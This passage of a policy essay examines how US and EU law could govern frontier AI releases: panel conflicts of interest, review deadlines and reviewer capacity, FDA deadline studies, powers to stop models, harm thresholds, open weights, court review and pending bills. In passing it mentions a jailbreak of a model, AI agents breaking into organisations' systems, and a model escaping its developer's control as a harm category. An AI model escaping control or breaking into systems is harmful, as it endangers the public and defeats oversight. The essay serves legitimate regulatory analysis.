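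Neither study was an experiment. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, in which case the payments did not cause the opinions. The direction of cause matters less for choosing members than for the science, because a panel that a company has helped to select is biased either way. It is less clear how well the numbers apply to AI, because AI developers may have ties to most of the specialists in their field through past employment and shares, which drug companies rarely do.

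### Who should be excluded, and from what

Excluding everyone with ties to industry would make a panel less competent. A 2007 study by Eastern Research Group for the FDA found that advisory committee members who needed a conflict-of-interest waiver tended to have stronger publication records than those who did not. A panel without anyone who had trained a large model might miss that Heron's developer had tested the model with an unsuitable prompt, and this could be a worse error than a small bias.

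The rule for experts with ties to a developer should depend on the type of tie. Those who currently work for the developer, advise it for pay or own its shares should not vote on its models. Shares create a large incentive. A former engineer with $2 million of a developer's stock, for example, would lose $200,000 if the panel's decision cut the stock's value by 10%. Shareholders should not vote on rivals' models either, because only a few companies compete at the frontier and blocking a rival might raise the value of their stock. In most drug decisions, by contrast, a company's shareholders may have no stake in another company's cancer treatment. Selling the shares would solve the problem, but owners of stock in private companies often have to wait until the company permits a sale.

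Having worked for a developer is a weaker reason to exclude an expert than holding its shares. Recusal from the former employer's models for a year would probably be enough, and the expert could still assess other developers' models. A two-year ban on joining the panel would last through several generations of models, leaving the expert's knowledge out of date. Recusal should cover the discussion as well as the vote, since a respected member can persuade the others before the vote.

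The rules should also cover the jobs members take after they leave the panel. The EU regulation sets no waiting period, so a member could join a developer within days of leaving. Banning such moves for six to twelve months would make it harder for a developer to reward a favourable vote with a job. Full-time officials would need pay during that time, or few people could afford to accept the post.

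Developers' current employees can still contribute without voting. The FDA gives industry a non-voting representative on many of its committees, and an AI panel could similarly question a developer's engineers. Secondments, in which a company lends staff to a government body, bring in even more recent knowledge. But secondees expect to return to the company, so they are better suited to building test software than to judging results. The government body should pay their salaries and not assign them to work on the company's models.

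### Pay, security clearance and lay members

A body that pays badly will depend more on secondees and on people with other income. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year. If one specialist cost $400,000, including overheads, that budget would pay for 25 specialists and leave nothing for computing. Part-time experts also need to be paid for work they start themselves, including alerts the authority did not request. Otherwise, members with rich employers will do most of that work.

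A few members will need security clearance to see secret evidence, and the executive could get around the rules on removal by withdrawing a member's clearance. American courts are very reluctant to review such decisions. The EU has a milder version of this problem, because the Commission may consider "security concerns" when it chooses panel members for a task. A law could reduce the danger by letting members without clearance keep their seats and vote using a summary of the secret evidence, and by requiring an independent reviewer to confirm that there were grounds for any withdrawal.

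Requiring security clearance also narrows the choice of experts. The EU panel has members from Canada, China, Egypt and the United States, and a national security agency would probably refuse clearance to many of them. A small cleared group could examine the secret evidence, and the full panel could deal with the rest.

It is easier to find lay members, who have no technical training, without ties to developers than it is to find such specialists. Lay members can ask why a panel of specialists has treated a doubtful result as settled, and they may notice when the panel has stopped questioning a company its members all know. But they cannot check whether a test of hacking ability was any good, and one or two of them don't represent the public well enough to choose an acceptable level of risk for it. They would be most useful on a separate committee that reviewed declarations of interest, decided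 on recusals and investigated complaints against panel members. Specialists from a small field are less suited to this work because they would be judging former colleagues and possible future employers.

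## Review deadlines, powers to stop a release, and appeals

Heron's panel might run out of time before it finishes its tests, even if its members are excellent and no minister can dismiss them. The law has to specify whether the developer may then release the model, who can stop Heron later if new evidence appears, and who can overturn a mistaken stop.

### What happens when a review runs late

When reviewers miss a deadline, the law could allow the release, forbid it until they finish, or give them extra time if they explain why they need it.

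OpenAI proposed release by default in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but it could only recommend safeguards. The developer would make the decision and publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension of the deadline instead.

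Under OpenAI's plan, the public loses information more than protection when a review misses its deadline, because the developer could release Heron even after a damning evaluation. If the evaluator could refuse a release, allowing release after a missed deadline would be much more dangerous, because a model the evaluator would have refused could be released if the review ran late.

Refusal by default removes this danger but lets officials stop a model by doing nothing. An official who disliked Heron's developer could leave the file unread, and a court would have no signed decision to examine. The agency would also have little reason to hurry, because the delay would hurt the developer and its customers rather than the agency.

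An extension with reasons is probably the best of these rules if it has a limit. Without a limit, an agency could keep extending its deadline, which would amount to refusal by default. The law could allow one 30-day extension if the reviewers name the unfinished tests in writing, and require a signed decision when it ends. The review period should start only when the developer has handed over everything the reviewers need. Otherwise, a developer that expected release by default could deliver its test logs on day 25 and wait for the deadline to pass.

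### How many reviewers a deadline requires

Suppose developers release 30 frontier models or major new versions a year, or about six for each of the roughly five frontier laboratories that the Institute for Security and Technology counts. If one team needs 30 days for each review, the reviews would take 900 team-days a year, equivalent to about 2.5 teams working every day of the year. An agency with three teams would therefore keep them busy 82% of the time.

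Three teams would be enough if releases were evenly spaced, but developers often rush to respond to a competitor's launch. If five developers submit models on the same day, three reviews start immediately, and the other two start on day 30 and end on day 60. If models can be released by default after 30 days, two of the five would reach the public without any review. A developer that knew about the queue could submit during a busy week to avoid review.

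Queues would form even without such planning. If submissions arrived at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 20 days with three teams and about three days with four. But four teams would be idle 38% of the time on average, and a budget committee might mistake that spare capacity for waste.

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is small for this work. Three teams of eight specialists, at $400,000 per specialist, would use nearly all of it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this insufficient. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The Institute for Security and Technology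 expects specialists' pay, rather than computing, to be the main constraint, because testing a model takes far less computation than training one.

### Evidence from the FDA's deadlines

Even a fully staffed agency may decide badly if it has to decide quickly. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA, which promises to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. It accepted such targets in the 1990s in exchange for the power to charge drug companies fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

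In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to turn out to be unsafe. Of these drugs, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter then published a correction, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, the new figures were 15% of the 88 approved near a deadline and 5% of the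 226 others. He admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records also lacked many.

The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors in the records could noticeably change the result. The 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined "just before" differently.

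*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions pile up before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had an interest in the result, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter's side was defending its earlier work.

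The FDA's deadlines clearly affect when it decides, but whether they make its decisions worse is uncertain. Difficult drugs take longer to review and may also be more likely to cause problems later, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody rushed. AI reviewers could make the effect of deadlines easier to study by recording how many planned tests they had finished when they decided on each model. The FDA's experience is also weak evidence about release by default, because its reviewers had at least approved the drugs.

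### Who could stop a model, and for how long

A review that ends on time can still miss something, so most proposals also include a power to stop a model. They differ mainly in how much an official has to prove before using that power.

Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress in October 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

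Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, from 10 June, seems broader than the draft bill. The Institute for Security and Technology describes it as a testing regime like the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. A model can fail a test without posing a near-term risk to more than 50 people, and an agency that can refuse a certificate has more power than one that must persuade a judge. An Anthropic spokesperson nonetheless said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 arrived two days after the framework and may explain why the bill restricts officials so tightly.

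In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress build on CAISI to create an AI security review agency. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared, it could conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. An independent party would have to validate the concern, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. If the agency missed its deadlines, the order would lapse. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President could probably still dismiss them, because the agency would issue binding orders.

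Sexton prefers to decide earlier. One of his two options is to have CAISI check whether every frontier model is safe before release. CAISI could block a release for a limited time, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the public. He accepts that this would concentrate power in the executive, and that an administration could use that power for reasons other than safety.

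| | Anthropic's draft bill | Rasser's agency | Sexton's CAISI filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The agency | CAISI |
| Test | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from three causes | For emergency orders, a credible and acute threat, independently validated | Whether the model is safe to release |
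| How long | As long as the court orders | Temporary, and lapses if the agency misses its deadlines | A limited period |
| Appeal | To a higher court | To the courts | No special procedure, so only the general law on agency decisions |

The June shutdown shows how the proposals differ. Under Anthropic's bill, Lutnick would have had to show a judge the evidence from Amazon. He might still have acted quickly, because judges can issue temporary orders within a day. But he would probably have lost if weaker models could do the same things as Fable. Rasser's agency could have kept Fable offline for all 18 days that the controls lasted, but it would have had to give Anthropic a written, validated finding. Sexton's filter would have required a decision before launch, when nobody had yet reported Amazon's jailbreak, so a filter also needs an emergency power.

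### Whether the thresholds are too high

Anthropic's figures of 50 people and $1 billion also appear in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That draft covers weapons of mass destruction in general, but Anthropic's bill covers only biological ones, so it would apparently not apply to a model that helped someone make nerve gas.

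The thresholds may be too high, partly because no incident so far has come close to them. Baker Botts notes that the incidents developers have disclosed did not cause widespread deaths or $1 billion of damage, although AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Officials would have to argue from forecasts of larger harms, and forecasts are the weakest part of the evidence. Harm can also add up across many smaller incidents. If criminals used Wren for 300 break-ins that cost $5 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a judge might consider each break-in separately. Requiring a near-term risk creates another gap, because a terrorist who learns from a model how to make a pathogen may need months to produce it.

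Supporters of high thresholds worry more about arbitrary bans. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that, after the Fable order, Anthropic warned that the government's approach could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Testers can find a narrow jailbreak in almost any model, so if one were enough for a ban, officials could choose which developer to punish. Under a high threshold, officials would have to show that the flaw matters. Anthropic benefits from such a rule, but so would a smaller developer with less influence in Washington.

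The thresholds set only the size of the harm (H in the simple rule for release), not its probability (p), which both sides tend to overlook. Heron could cause $50 billion of damage, fifty times the threshold. If a judge required the attack to be more likely than not, Heron would stay on the market even at the top of the panel's range, 3%. If any foreseeable chance were enough, the judge would have to stop it even at the bottom, 0.5%, where the simple rule favours release. The same bill could therefore be far too weak or far too strict, depending on how a judge read the word "risk". Congress could reduce this uncertainty by also setting a minimum probability.

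The dispute would also matter less if officials could use milder measures than a ban. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and conditional deployment for a model that provides moderate help with misuse. Congress could then keep a high threshold for complete shutdowns and set a lower one for orders that leave most users unaffected.

### Updates, internal use and open weights

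A review deadline works best for a model that a company launches once, on a known date, and runs on its own servers. Many models are not released this way.

Developers update their models often. If five developers each released an update every month, full 30-day reviews of the 60 updates a year would keep almost five teams busy, on top of the 2.5 teams needed for major releases. If updates needed no review, a developer could get a modest version of Heron approved and add the dangerous abilities later. OpenAI's blueprint asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. One option is to check every update for three days, which would occupy half a team, and do a full review only if the scores had risen by more than a published amount.

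OpenAI would rely mainly on periodic assessments by certified outside organisations to oversee models that developers use only internally. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt a model's use as well as its release. Stopping an internal model is technically easy because it runs on the developer's own computers, but officials have to know that it exists. A law should therefore start the review period when a model reaches a given capability in training or testing, rather than when the developer plans to sell it.

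The choice of default matters most for models with open weights. Suppose that the benefits of Heron and the risk of an attack are both spread evenly over two years, and that the review runs 30 days late. Withholding the model for those 30 days costs about $20 million in lost benefits, a twenty-fourth of $500 million. Releasing it on the developer's servers for the same period carries an expected harm of about $36 million, and the agency can still withdraw it afterwards. These figures are close enough that a modest change in the estimates would change which option is better. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them on day 30, so the public faces the full expected harm of $875 million.

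The law could therefore set different defaults for hosted access and for publishing weights. If the reviewers had not decided after one extension, the developer could offer Heron through its own servers, with monitoring, but could not publish the weights until they did. To prevent an endless delay, the developer should be able to ask a court to set a final date.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that duties to report incidents barely apply to open models, because a developer cannot observe what people do with downloaded weights. The agency would have to collect reports from victims and security companies instead.

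### What a court can review

A court reviewing a decision to stop a release asks whether officials had legal authority, followed the required procedure, gave rational reasons and respected the developer's constitutional rights. It does not usually decide for itself how dangerous the model is.

The main issue in Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the Fable order was whether the government had the authority to issue it. Rasser reports that the company relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down President Trump's emergency tariffs. A clear AI statute would solve this problem because the government would no longer have to rely on export law.

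Due process is the right to a fair hearing before the government takes away something a person or company is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider this a small obstacle, but they advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that right begins. If Heron's developer had a right to release the model once it passed the tests, a later refusal would require more procedure than if the right began only with a certificate.

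Anthropic's litigation over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation shows how courts examine the government's reasons for a restriction. Tech Policy Press reports that the company argued the designation was arbitrary and violated its rights to free speech and due process. At a hearing in March, Judge Rita Lin said the government's measures did not appear "tailored to the stated national security concern" (Bloomberg Government's *Judge Calls US Government Ban on Anthropic AI ‘Troubling’* (2026)). A federal judge in California then temporarily blocked the government's action, while an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk. The case concerns the government's dealings with a supplier, so it is only a rough guide to how courts would treat a ban on sales to the public.

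Ordinary litigation is too slow for most AI decisions. Legion sued on 23 June, eleven days after Lutnick's letter, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to "reevaluate". A court may dismiss such a case because no order remains to cancel, which leaves the legal question open for the next developer. An AI law could require a first hearing within a few days. It could also send technical disputes to experts who had not worked on the original review, since judges are poorly placed to decide whether Heron's copied networks were realistic.

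Lawmakers also have to decide what happens to the model during an appeal. If it runs on the developer's servers, a judge could let trusted customers use it in the meantime. If the developer plans to release the weights openly, the stop should remain in force until the appeal is decided, because the release could not be undone if the developer lost.

Appeals mostly protect developers. A company barred from selling Heron can easily show a loss, but a hospital that fears an attack may struggle to convince an American court that it has a concrete injury. Officials who want to avoid lawsuits would have a reason to approve models of doubtful safety. Congress could correct this by letting the expert panel, or a public advocate, ask a court to review a release.

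### The free-speech objection to licensing

Some American lawyers object that requiring a licence to release a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

The leading precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed that his source code, the version people can read, was speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal ruling as excluding object code, the version that only instructs a computer. The ruling is not binding, so the status of software remains unsettled.

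Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. This is plausible, because weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation. But they also accept that text people write with a model is probably protected, so a developer could argue that a ban on Heron restricts its users' speech.

Even if a court accepted that argument, Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing procedure with enough safeguards. They favour restricting dangerous models, and other lawyers may be less confident. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. A censor had to decide within a short, fixed period, then go to court to justify any refusal and bear the burden of proof. The court reviewing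 the refusal also had to rule promptly.

If judges applied these conditions to AI, Anthropic's draft bill would come close to meeting them, because the Commerce Department would have to go to court before stopping anything. A scheme that refused releases by default and set no time limit on reviews would probably not meet them. American lawmakers who want to let reviewers withhold open weights should combine that power with firm deadlines and quick access to a judge.

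### Where the bills stand after the November 2026 elections

Congress has not yet passed a law that lets anyone approve or stop a frontier model. Saxena reported in September that eleven bills split off from the Great American AI Act had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is now rewriting, and bring the package to a vote in December.

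Several other proposals would let the government stop a model:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the technical means to shut down their systems. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a narrower power, for systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents. Only the broader version would let officials act before an incident.
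- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created a federal safety agency.
- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

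The Senate draft seems to be the revived bill from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes. Newsquawk, relaying unnamed sources from the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. The dispute was reportedly about whether to give the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions (court orders to stop an activity) or only require developers to disclose risks. This second-hand report may be incomplete.

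Democrats won majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the poll doesn't show how many of those voters cared about model releases rather than electricity bills. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess incidents.

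Democrats cannot pass a law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican senators. President Trump has rejected calls for more oversight and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour. Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
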